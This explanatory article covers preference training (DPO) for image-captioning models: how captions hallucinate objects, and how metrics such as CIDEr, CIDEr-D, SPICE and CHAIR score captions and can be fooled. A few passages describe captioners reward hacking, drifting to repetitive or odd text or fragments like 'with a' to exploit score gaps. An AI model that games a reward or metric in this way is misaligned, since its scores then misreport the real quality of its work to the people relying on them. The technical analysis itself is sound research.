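# Preference training for image captioning: hallucination, the CIDEr metric and human judgement

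## Image captions, hallucinations and training on preference pairs

Image captioning means describing a picture in words. Most captioning systems are now vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and write text as output. Their captions are fluent and often detailed, but they often mention things that are not in the picture. The usual remedy is preference training, in which researchers collect pairs of captions for the same image, mark the better one in each pair, and fine-tune the model on those pairs. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) calls this the standard way to reduce invented objects.

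### How a model writes a caption

*Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) describes the two main parts of a captioning system. A visual encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model turns those numbers and a prompt, such as "Please describe this image in detail", into text.

The text comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the tokens already written. The program picks one token (under greedy decoding, always the most probable), adds it to the caption and repeats the step, until it picks a special token that ends the text. The probability of a whole caption is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

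$$\pi(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $q$ the prompt, $y$ the caption, $y_t$ its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Each token's probability depends on $y_{<t}$ as well as the image, so once a caption has reached "sitting on top of a", those words also affect the next token.

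### COCO and its short captions

Much captioning research uses Microsoft COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of photographs. Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) gathered its 328,000 images from the photo site Flickr. They searched largely for pairs of objects, such as a dog and a car, because a search for "dog" alone tends to return large, centred portraits of dogs. The resulting scenes are cluttered, averaging 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories. Crowd workers marked which categories appear in each image and traced the outlines of the objects.

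Lin and colleagues planned 91 categories, but their 2014 release has outlines for only 80. They dropped hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many of them, windows and doors because they were ambiguous, and plates because they were confused with bowls. A program that checks captions against these labels can therefore look up a fork or a dog but not a window.

COCO also has reference captions, the human descriptions against which researchers score a model's output. For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, write five captions for each image. The instructions asked for all the important parts of the scene, no unimportant details and at least eight words. A typical caption is "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building". Five writers are better than one because people differ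 in what they mention. Chen and colleagues found that writers usually name an elephant if there is one, but use a word like "bright" inconsistently. They collected 40 captions for each of 5,000 test images, since many automatic scores agree better with human judgement when they have more references. By the time of the survey *From Show to Tell* (2021), COCO was the most commonly used captioning dataset.

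Current models write much longer descriptions when asked for detail. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model that researchers still use as a test bed, averages about 90 words per COCO image in Lee's measurements, roughly ten times the length of the bus caption. A 90-word description can contain many more errors, and much of its correct detail will be detail that the COCO writers left out because they followed their instructions.

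### Hallucination and language habits

A hallucination is content in a caption that the image does not support. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) count wrong objects, attributes and relationships as hallucinations in *V-DPO*. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a picture of a plate of food that a captioning model described as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". There is no fork in the picture, so the caption contains an object hallucination. The model would have got an attribute wrong if it had described the broccoli as purple, and a relationship wrong if it had put the broccoli next to the plate.

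To find out why the captioner mentioned a fork, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two helper models. One predicted objects from the image alone, and for this picture it listed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The other predicted each word from the words before it, without the image, and its top guesses for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl. The error came from the captioner having learned that captions that mention a plate of food often go on to mention cutlery. Researchers call such regularities language priors.

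The same pattern held across the captioners in that study, where those that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the text-only model would also have made. Invented objects also came late, on average at position 6 in sentences of about 9 words, and "sitting" or "top" often preceded an invented dining table. This evidence is correlational, but a further comparison supports it. Rohrbach and colleagues blocked one captioner from naming absent objects and compared its sentences with the originals. After the point where the original had invented something, the remaining words differed 47.3% of the time, so one wrong word can lead to others. In one example, an invented cat was followed by an invented chair. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) has similar cases from other captioners, including surfboards, kites and beach umbrellas that were not in the picture.

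Those were small recurrent networks. Today's models are far larger but still depend on language, partly because a vision-language model usually starts from a language model already trained on huge amounts of text. Xie and colleagues measured how far such a model separates accurate from hallucinated text, once with the image and once without it. Before preference training, the distribution of this separation had the same shape in both cases, and most of the model's ability to tell accurate from hallucinated text came from the words.

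A captioning model needs a language prior to write sentences, and when an object is half hidden, a guess from context is often correct. The prior becomes a problem when it outweighs what is visible in the image.

### From pairs to a reward

Ordinary caption training raises the probability of each token in a human-written caption, given the tokens before it. It includes no captions marked as bad, which preference pairs supply. Judging which of two texts is better is also often easier than writing a good one.

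To learn from such judgements one needs a rule that connects them to numbers. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each caption has a reward $r$, and that the chance of a judge choosing caption $y_w$ over caption $y_l$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid v, q) = \sigma\big(r(v,q,y_w) - r(v,q,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

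Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 2 about 0.88. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability.

The assumption that a single number can score each caption is strong. A judge may dislike a caption for mentioning a fork that isn't in the image, and may also dislike one for leaving out half the scene. Both faults can affect which caption the judge chooses, but the label on the pair does not record which fault decided the choice.

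The older way to use the rewards has two stages. A separate network first learns to predict $r$ from the pairs. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the captioning model $\pi_\theta$ to earn a high reward while staying close to $\pi_0$, the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(v,q,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid v,q)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid v,q)\big)$$

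KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here it is the average, over captions sampled from the trained model, of the log-ratio of the caption's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, which is needed because a learned reward is accurate only for captions like those it was fitted on. Without the penalty, the captioner can drift towards odd text that earns a high reward, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024) saw repetitions and grammatical errors when they used reinforcement learning to raise a learned caption score without such a penalty.

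### The DPO loss

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train on preferences without a reward network or reinforcement learning. Most work on hallucination in captions now uses their method, DPO, which has a short derivation.

It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward, the best model is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted:

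$$\pi^*(y \mid v,q) = \frac{1}{Z(v,q)}\, \pi_0(y \mid v,q)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(v,q,y)\Big)$$

Substituting this expression into the objective gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$ plus a constant. The objective is therefore largest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$. A smaller $\beta$ makes differences in reward matter more. If one caption's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e$, about 2.7, when $\beta = 0.1$, but by only about 1.1 when $\beta = 1$.

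The obstacle is $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible caption. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the formula round and solved for the reward:

$$r(v,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid v,q)}{\pi_0(y \mid v,q)} + \beta \log Z(v,q)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same image and prompt. $Z$ is identical for both captions, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute. Put the model under training in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the observed choices to be as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, write it with the image among the inputs, which in the notation used here gives:

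$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v,q)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid v,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid v,q)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid v,q)}\right)$$

Training averages this over all pairs. Most papers call the frozen copy of the starting model the reference model and write it as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This model is unrelated to reference captions.

In this hypothetical example, $\beta = 0.1$, the value Wang and colleagues used. After some training, the better caption has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as probable as under the starting model. The worse caption has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as probable as before. The margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$, is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47, down from 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were zero.

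Each training step raises the log-probability of the better caption and lowers that of the worse one, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 in the example and under 0.01 once the margin reaches 5. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

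### When both captions become less probable

The loss depends on the two log-ratios only through their difference, which has an awkward consequence.

| Log-ratio, better caption | Log-ratio, worse caption | Margin (β = 0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the better caption has become about 55 times less probable, but the loss is the same as in the row above. The loss can therefore fall during training even as the model becomes less likely to produce the captions that judges chose.

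In practice, preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on this effect, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on both training and test data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied it in text-only language models, calling it likelihood displacement, and reduced it to the simplest case they could, with one prompt and single-token answers. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to favour "No" over "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

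Probabilities must add up to one, so whatever the better caption loses goes to other captions. This is harmless if it goes to a paraphrase, but it could also go to a caption with a different invented object. Razin and colleagues found that the effect grows as the two answers become more alike in the model's internal representation. That is a concern for captions because a corrected caption often differs from the original in only a few words. Up to the first difference, the two captions have the same tokens in the same context, so the terms for those tokens cancel in the loss, and the loss does not prevent their probabilities from changing.

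For vision-language models, the evidence is real but weaker than some descriptions of it suggest. Wang and colleagues observed that the probability of the chosen response often falls during DPO. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, while training InternVL3-14B on about 320,000 pairs from captioning and other visual tasks. Under standard DPO, the reward of the chosen responses rose, then sank to about +2, while that of the rejected responses dropped to about −25. Huang and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but a reward of +2 means that the chosen responses were still more probable on average than before training. Nearly all of the margin came from the drop in the rejected responses' reward. The model did get slightly worse at yes/no questions about which objects are present, with its score falling from 88.48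 to 86.89. With a modified loss that pushes down less on the rejected response once the margin is large enough, the score was 89.22.

### What the pairs teach about the image

The image $v$ appears in every term of the loss, but training may not use it. Wang and colleagues trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 pairs, then repeated the run with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on a question-answering benchmark for hallucination. If the better response in a pair is recognisable from its wording alone, the model can reduce the loss by learning about wording, and language habits were the source of the problem. The comparison covered only one small model and one benchmark, but when they added pairs in which the text stays fixed and only the image differs, along with a term that keeps the chosen response from losing probability, hallucination fell well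 below its level under plain DPO.

A more recent test provides less direct evidence for the same conclusion. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models a helpful written description alongside the image, then measured how much the preference for the accurate response weakened when they removed the description. After standard DPO, the preference hardly changed. Because they removed the text and not the image, the result is more about how models use context in general than how they use the image.

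Judging success by the training loss is therefore risky, so researchers score the finished captions instead. The best-known score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption's word sequences match those in the reference captions, but it can rank a caption with an invented object above a correct one. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, Rohrbach and colleagues compared the correct caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone" with another model's caption, which placed her on a bench that wasn't there. CIDEr gave the correct caption 0.54 and the one with the bench 0.87. Counting invented objects avoids that mistake but can favour a model that mentions less. The four preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Lee tested all hallucinated less than the original, but they also named fewer of the objects that were there. This leaves the question of how a change in a caption score relates to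 the accuracy of the captions and to what people think of them.

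## How CIDEr is computed and what the formula rewards

CIDEr stands for Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation. In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed the metric to measure how much a caption resembles what most people would write. To find this out, they collected 50 descriptions each of 1,000 photographs and 500 clip-art scenes. For a photograph of a long-haired cow, "A cow is standing in a field" is typical of the descriptions, while "This horned creature is getting his picture taken" is one writer's own idea.

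Vedantam and colleagues also needed human judgements of similarity to test the score against. Workers read a reference caption and two candidates, without seeing the picture, and said which candidate was more similar to the reference. The researchers separated similarity from quality because "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". When other workers saw the picture and chose the better of two captions, they often chose the longer one. CIDEr is meant to predict the similarity judgements, and overall it did so better than older scores. The researchers expected it to reward accuracy indirectly, since a caption that resembles what most people wrote will usually be true.

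### From word counts to a score

CIDEr first reduces each word to its stem, so that "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all become "fish". It then lists every n-gram, a run of n consecutive words, for n from one to four. For example, the 2-grams in "A dog on a sofa" are "a dog", "dog on", "on a" and "a sofa".

Each n-gram gets a weight. For n-gram $k$ in caption $y$ it is

$$g_k(y) = \frac{h_k(y)}{\sum_l h_l(y)}\,\log\frac{N}{N_k}$$

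where $h_k(y)$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the caption, $N$ is the number of images in the test set, and $N_k$ is the number of images with at least one reference that contains it. The first factor is the term frequency and the second the inverse document frequency, so the product goes by the name TF-IDF. An n-gram that turns up in the references of every image has weight zero, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. Vedantam and colleagues reasoned that words common to many images say little about any one of them. Agreement with the human judgements fell significantly when they took the rarity factor out.

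The formula is undefined for an n-gram that occurs in no reference, because $N_k$ is then zero. Lin and Vedantam, in *Source code for xmodaler.scorer.cider*, treat such an n-gram as if it occurred in one image, which gives it the highest possible weight.

The weights for all n-grams of one length form a vector $g^n$. CIDEr compares the caption's vector with that of each reference by their cosine, which is 1 when the two have the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 when they share none with any weight. It averages the cosines over the $m$ references $s_1, \dots, s_m$, then averages over the four lengths:

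$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(y,S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(y)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(y)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}, \qquad \mathrm{CIDEr}(y,S) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(y,S)$$

Vedantam and colleagues found that weighting the four n-gram lengths equally worked best. The longer n-grams capture word order and some grammar. Shared n-grams raise the numerator, while every n-gram in the caption adds to the denominator, so omissions and additions both lower the score.

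CIDEr rewards consensus by averaging a caption's cosine similarity over all the references. This average is highest when the caption's vector points in the same direction as the mean of the references' vectors, after each has been scaled to length 1. The ideal caption therefore contains the n-grams that most writers used, and a detail that one writer in five mentioned counts for about a fifth as much as one they all mentioned.

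### A worked example with single words

Take an invented test set of 1,000 images and consider single words only. One picture has the reference "a dog on a red sofa". The weights, using natural logarithms, are these:

| Word | Images with the word in a reference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1,000 | 0 |
| on | 500 | 0.69 |
| with | 300 | 1.20 |
| red | 100 | 2.30 |
| dog, ball | 50 each | 3.00 |
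| couch | 30 | 3.51 |
| sofa | 20 | 3.91 |
| puppy | 10 | 4.61 |
| crimson | 1 | 6.91 |

This calculation omits the term frequency's denominator, as Lin and Vedantam's code does, because rescaling a vector does not change a cosine. The squared weights of the reference add up to 30.06, so its vector has length 5.48. The caption "a dog on a sofa" lacks only "red". Its squared weights add up to 24.76, which is also the numerator of the cosine, and its vector has length 4.98. The cosine is 24.76 / (5.48 × 4.98), or about 0.91.

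Now suppose the picture shows a young dog on a deep red sofa, with no ball anywhere.

| Caption | True of the picture? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| a dog on a sofa | yes | 0.91 |
| a dog on a red sofa with a ball | no | 0.86 |
| a ball on a red sofa | no | 0.70 |
| a puppy on a red sofa | yes | 0.59 |
| a dog on a crimson sofa | yes | 0.53 |
| a puppy on a crimson couch | yes | 0.01 |

The last caption is a fair paraphrase of the reference, but "on" is the only word with any weight that they share. Replacing "dog" with "puppy" keeps the caption true but lowers the score by 0.41, compared with 0.30 for the false caption that replaces "dog" with "ball", because "puppy" is rarer than "ball". Leaving out the colour lowers the score much less than naming it in an unusual way.

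CIDEr also penalises an invented object more when its noun is rarer. If the noun after "with a" occurred in 300 images instead of 50, the cosine would be 0.96, and if it occurred in only one image, 0.62. Captioners tend to invent common objects, such as the dining tables that Rohrbach and colleagues found, so CIDEr penalises their typical hallucinations least.

With longer n-grams, the first two rows can change places. The caption with the ball contains the whole reference, so it has all of the reference's 2-, 3- and 4-grams. "A dog on a sofa" omits a word from the middle and keeps only one of the three 4-grams. If all n-grams longer than one word had equal weight, which is a simplification, the average score over the four lengths would be about 0.78 for the caption with the invented ball and 0.64 for the true one. An invention added to the end of a sentence can therefore lower the score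 less than an omission in the middle.

### CIDEr-D and its defences

Gaming a metric means getting a high score for a caption that people judge to be poor. Vedantam and colleagues saw ways to game CIDEr and published a modified version, CIDEr-D, in the same paper. The D stands for "Defended", according to Vedantam's notes to the code. CIDEr-D drops stemming, so captions must use the right forms of words. With stemming, "a dogs sits on sofa" would match "a dog sitting on sofas" perfectly.

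The other changes deal with repetition. In the example above, "a dog on a crimson sofa" scores 0.53 because "crimson" accounts for so much of the vector's length. Adding the words "dog sofa" at the end raises the cosine to 0.74, since "crimson" then accounts for less of it. To discourage such padding, CIDEr-D multiplies each cosine by a penalty that depends on the difference in length between caption and reference. A caption could still repeat safe words until it reached the right length, so CIDEr-D also clips the counts in the numerator, where an n-gram counts no more often than it occurs in the reference. The denominator keeps the full count, so repetition now lowers the score. Clipping reduces the padded caption's score from 0.74 to 0.37.

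The full formula for n-grams of one length is

$$\mathrm{CIDEr\text{-}D}_n(y,S) = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(y)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\;\frac{\min\big(g^n(y),\,g^n(s_j)\big)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(y)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

where $l$ is the length in words and the minimum applies to each n-gram separately. Here $\sigma$ is a constant, 6, and has nothing to do with the function $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The factor of 10 only brings the numbers closer to those of other scores. As before, the final score is the plain average over the four lengths. CIDEr-D ranked sentences much as the original did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Chen and colleagues adopted it for the COCO evaluation server, which computes scores for submitted captions, and a paper that reports "CIDEr" on COCO usually means CIDEr-D.

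CIDEr-D's defences are partial, and it can still score nonsense above a correct caption. In *CIDEr-R* (2021), dos Santos, Colombini and Avila wrote a jumble of words that begins "A bird sitting on the on on on" and scored it against a 22-word reference about a bird, a cow and a dog. On the scale where papers multiply CIDEr-D by 100, the jumble got 201.1, while "A cow and a dog on a street", which they counted as a correct description, got 12.5. Trial-and-error training can also produce captions that exploit such gaps, and *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) reported this with fragments like "with a".

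### What the length penalty does to long captions

With $\sigma = 6$, the penalty factor for a caption $d$ words longer or shorter than the reference is $e^{-d^2/72}$. It is about 0.71 at 5 words and 0.25 at 10. At 40 words it is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, so the caption scores almost zero against that reference however much the two overlap.

This does little harm to captions like COCO's, which dos Santos and colleagues report average 10.5 words, with a standard deviation of 2.2. But CIDEr-D is close to zero for a 90-word description, however accurate it is. Sarto and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on the COCO test images with two prompts. When asked to describe the image briefly, it averaged 14.5 words and scored 69.6 on CIDEr. With its default prompt, it averaged 49.5 words and scored 0.3. CLIP-S, which compares the caption with the image, rose slightly from 0.785 to 0.813, which suggests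 that the longer descriptions were no worse.

A few short captions can supply nearly all of a model's CIDEr score, so average length alone does not determine it. In the same comparison, IDEFICS-3 wrote 123.6 words on average and still scored 8.3, presumably because some of its captions were short.

The length penalty treats a 10-word difference the same whether the reference has 10 words or 40. dos Santos and colleagues found this to be a problem with #PraCegoVer, a collection of Portuguese image descriptions that Instagram users write for blind readers. The descriptions average 37.8 words, with a standard deviation of 26.8. If two of them differed in length by one standard deviation, the penalty would multiply their similarity by about 0.00005. The researchers' alternative, CIDEr-R, replaces the 72 in the penalty with the square of the reference's length, so a 10-word difference from a 40-word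 reference gives a factor of 0.94 instead of 0.25. CIDEr-R also adds a separate penalty for repeated words.

### Reading a reported score

CIDEr-D runs from 0 to 10, and papers usually multiply it by 100. A reported 120 is therefore a score of 1.20, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.12 after the length penalty. In practice, no caption reaches the maximum, because it would have to be identical to every reference and the references differ. A caption that copied one of five references word for word would score 200 for that match, plus whatever it shared with the other four.

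Human captions do not score especially well on CIDEr. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each COCO test image and scored these captions as if a machine had written them. They got 85.4 against five references and 91.0 against 40. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia, 2020) reports 88 for human captions on COCO and 105 for a captioning system. The gap has since grown, with Sarto and colleagues reporting 87.6 for human captions and 146.0 for BLIP-2, a model fine-tuned on COCO captions. One would expect this gap because CIDEr rewards average phrasing. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of COCO captions picks up that phrasing, while any one writer departs from it somewhere. The formula therefore supports Caglayan and colleagues' advice against using such scores to claim that a system has matched people.

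Scores from different test sets are not comparable either. When dos Santos and colleagues trained the same captioning architecture on several datasets, it scored 120.5 on COCO, 45.3 on Flickr30k (another set of photographs with five captions each) and 4.7 on a 63,000-image part of #PraCegoVer. Harder images or less training data may explain some of the drop, but the number of references, their length and the rarity weights also changed, and one cannot tell from the scores how much each factor contributed.

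CIDEr scores can differ widely between datasets even when people wrote all the texts. In *Towards Understanding Sample Variance in Visually Grounded Language Generation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020) scored human texts against other human texts about the same images, using rarity weights from COCO for all three datasets. The average was 86 for COCO, 65 for Flickr30k and 11 for VIST, a collection of stories that people wrote about series of photographs.

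Scores for human captions also vary between images in the same test set. The five human captions for a COCO image of a man riding an elephant averaged 253 against one another, while those for an image of heavy traffic averaged 24. Zhu and colleagues put this down partly to how often the words occur in COCO. Judging by the captions, a simpler reason is how much the writers' wording varied. All five elephant captions mention a man and an elephant and describe the scene in much the same words. The traffic writers chose "taxi cabs", "highway", "high way" and "city street", and the caption about taxi cabs scored only 4. The gap between the two images would remain even if all ten captions were equally accurate.

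The rarity weights normally come from the test set's references, so scoring the same captions on only part of the set can change their scores. With a single image, every n-gram has weight zero, so the score is zero too. Vedantam warns of this in his notes and recommends using the weights from COCO's validation images when there are only a few images to score.

### What the formula leaves out

CIDEr's calculation doesn't use the image. An invented object lowers the score only because the references lack the word for it, and a true detail that no writer mentioned lowers it in the same way. In the worked example, "with a ball" would lower the score by the same amount even if there were a ball on the sofa. Since COCO's writers skipped unimportant details, a model that describes the background correctly will often lose points for it.

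Synonyms get no credit, and neither does a more specific word. Extra references help, since one of five writers may have chosen "puppy" or "couch", but the average then gives that word only a share of the credit. dos Santos and colleagues show that a false caption can outscore true ones, using the single reference "A young girl is preparing to blow out her candle". Changing "girl" to "dog" gave a false caption that scored 537.4. The true caption "A young girl is about to blow out her candle" scored 452.3, and a looser true description that began "A kid is to blow out the single candle" scored 60.8. CIDEr-D ranked the correct caption higher in only one of their 15 pairs, but they built the pairs to expose weaknesses, so that figure doesn't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

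Caglayan and colleagues took one human caption for every COCO image in a test set, scored it against the other four, and then replaced every "woman" with "man". CIDEr-D fell only from 0.896 to 0.889, so a system that always made this mistake would score almost as well as one that never did. The drop is small partly because "woman" made up just 0.54% of the words, which means it appeared in roughly one caption in 18. The affected captions lost something like a seventh of their score.

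Replacing every "a" with a marker for an unknown word lowered the score to 0.490, about as much as replacing the same number of content words at random. Faults of this kind affect CIDEr far more than they would affect a reader. Although "a" by itself has almost no weight, it is part of many longer n-grams, and the marker, which occurs in no reference, presumably got the highest weight.

Some researchers now leave CIDEr out where these problems are worst. *GaussianVLM* (2025) does not use it for long descriptions of objects in three-dimensional scenes, because a caption can get the surroundings right and the object wrong and still score highly. *CLIP-CC-Bench* (2026) notes that n-gram scores systematically miss paraphrases in paragraph-length descriptions of videos.

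### BLEU, METEOR and SPICE

Papers often report CIDEr next to three other scores that compare a caption with references. The oldest is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) devised for machine translation in *Bleu*. For each n-gram length up to four, it computes the share of the caption's n-grams that occur in some reference, again with clipped counts, and then takes the geometric mean of these shares. It also lowers the score of captions shorter than the references. BLEU gives common and rare n-grams equal weight, so stock phrases count for more than they do in CIDEr. Caglayan and colleagues searched for the single sentence that would get the best BLEU if a system gave it for every COCO image, and found "A pizza is sitting on top of a table". Its BLEU on single words was 46.4, against 75.2 for a trained captioner, while its CIDEr-D was 0.07, against 1.06. The comparison is biased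 against BLEU because they chose the sentence to score well on it, but it does show how rarity weights lower the score of a stock caption.

METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005), also designed for translation, pairs up the words of the caption and the reference one by one. Two words can match if they are identical, share a stem or are synonyms. The score combines precision, the share of the caption's words that are matched, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are matched. It gives more weight to recall and takes off points when the matched words are scattered. METEOR uses only the best-matching reference, so it rewards similarity to one person's caption more than similarity to the whole set.

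SPICE moves further from wording. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, pointed out that "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share a run of five words but describe very different pictures. Their method parses each caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations, such as girl, girl–young and girl–on top of–court. It pools the lists from all the references and merges synonyms. With $P$ as the share of the caption's items that match and $R$ as the share of the references' items that do,

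$$\mathrm{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the sofa example, the reference yields four items: dog, sofa, sofa–red and dog–on–sofa. "A dog on a sofa" contains three of them and nothing else, so it scores 0.86. The caption with the invented ball contains all four plus two more, the ball and its relation to the rest, so it scores 0.80. SPICE would therefore rank the true caption first, while CIDEr, with its longer n-grams, could rank it second. But SPICE does not use the image either, so the caption with the ball would still score 0.80 if the ball were really there and the writer of the reference had not mentioned it.

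## How hallucination in captions is counted

Since CIDEr and SPICE do not use the image, counting invented objects directly takes a list of what is in the picture. COCO has such lists, and Rohrbach and colleagues built CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) on them. It has two versions, one per object mention and one per caption:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

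The program that counts hallucinations splits a caption into words, makes each word singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO categories. "Player", for example, maps to the category person. The program ignores words that aren't on the list. It treats some two-word compounds as units, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog.

It then takes the objects in the image from two sources: COCO's object labels and, by the same word matching, the reference captions. A mention is a hallucination if its category appears in neither. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone made the hallucination rate too high. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which have no label. Caption writers often leave out objects that the annotators labelled.

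### Coverage and F1

Neither version of CHAIR penalizes a caption for leaving objects out, so a model that described every picture as "a nice photograph" would have a CHAIRs of zero. Researchers therefore also report object coverage, or recall, which is the share of the objects in the image that the caption names. F1 combines coverage with precision, the share of the named objects that are in the image, using the same formula that SPICE applies to its items.

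Suppose an image shows a person, a dog, a frisbee and a bench. Caption A names the person, the dog, the frisbee and a sports ball that isn't there. Caption B names only the person and the dog.

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIRi | 25% | 0% |
| Object coverage | 75% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

B scores better on hallucination rate alone, while A scores better on F1. F1 also involves a value judgement, because it fixes how much errors count relative to omissions, and a reader who cannot see the picture may mind an invented ball much more than a missing frisbee.

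CHAIRi also depends on how often a caption repeats objects. If caption A mentioned the dog and the person two more times each, it would have eight object mentions with one error, and its CHAIRi would fall from 25% to 12.5% although it named nothing new. Such repetition is common in long captions. Lee found that 57 to 65% of the object mentions in captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and its preference-trained versions repeat a category the caption has already named. The original model's CHAIRi was 14.4%, but 26.4% of the distinct objects it named were hallucinations. Two of the preference-trained versions ranked in the opposite order on these two rates, though by very small margins.

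F1 has the same problem. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, used CHAIRi as the error rate and got an F1 of 82.9 out of 100 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lee counted distinct objects and got 76.9. They used different samples of 500 COCO images, but coverage was almost the same (80.1% and 80.5%), so nearly all of the gap comes from how they counted. F1 scores from different papers are comparable only if both papers used the same unit.

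### Caption length and the prompt

CHAIRs rises with the number of objects in a caption, even if the model is no less accurate about each object. If each object had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 14% of captions with three objects and 40% of captions with ten objects would contain an error.

Studies of the same model can differ by this much. Wang and Lai measured a CHAIRs of 57.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that writes very long captions, and quote 24.8% for the same model from *HaloProbe*. The CHAIRi values were much closer, at 9.5% and 8.0%. A difference in caption length would produce this pattern, but the two studies also used different images.

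CHAIRi is less sensitive to length, but it still changes with the prompt. When Lee asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe images "briefly" instead of "in detail", the average caption shrank from 90 words to 74 and CHAIRi fell from 14.4% to 11.5%, while coverage dropped by only about 1.5 points. A training method that lowers CHAIRi by three points has therefore reduced it about as much as changing one phrase in the prompt did. Comparing models at equal coverage would remove only part of such a difference, because the change of prompt hardly affected coverage.

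### How often CHAIR is wrong

Matching words against a list takes little computation and is repeatable, but it ignores context. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption saying that an empty park looks like a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. It also counts objects named in quoted text, such as a shirt with the words "cat in the house". CHAIR misses real errors too. If the picture shows one person and the caption describes two, CHAIR counts no hallucination because the category "person" is present.

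In the most detailed recent check, Wang and Lai examined the 440 objects that CHAIR counted as hallucinations in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of 500 COCO images. They used simple rules to pick out cases where the word did not refer to an object or the caption said the object was absent. Claude Opus 5.5, a vision-language model, then judged each of the remaining 313 against the picture twice, without knowing the labels.

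| What the word or the picture turned out to be | Cases |
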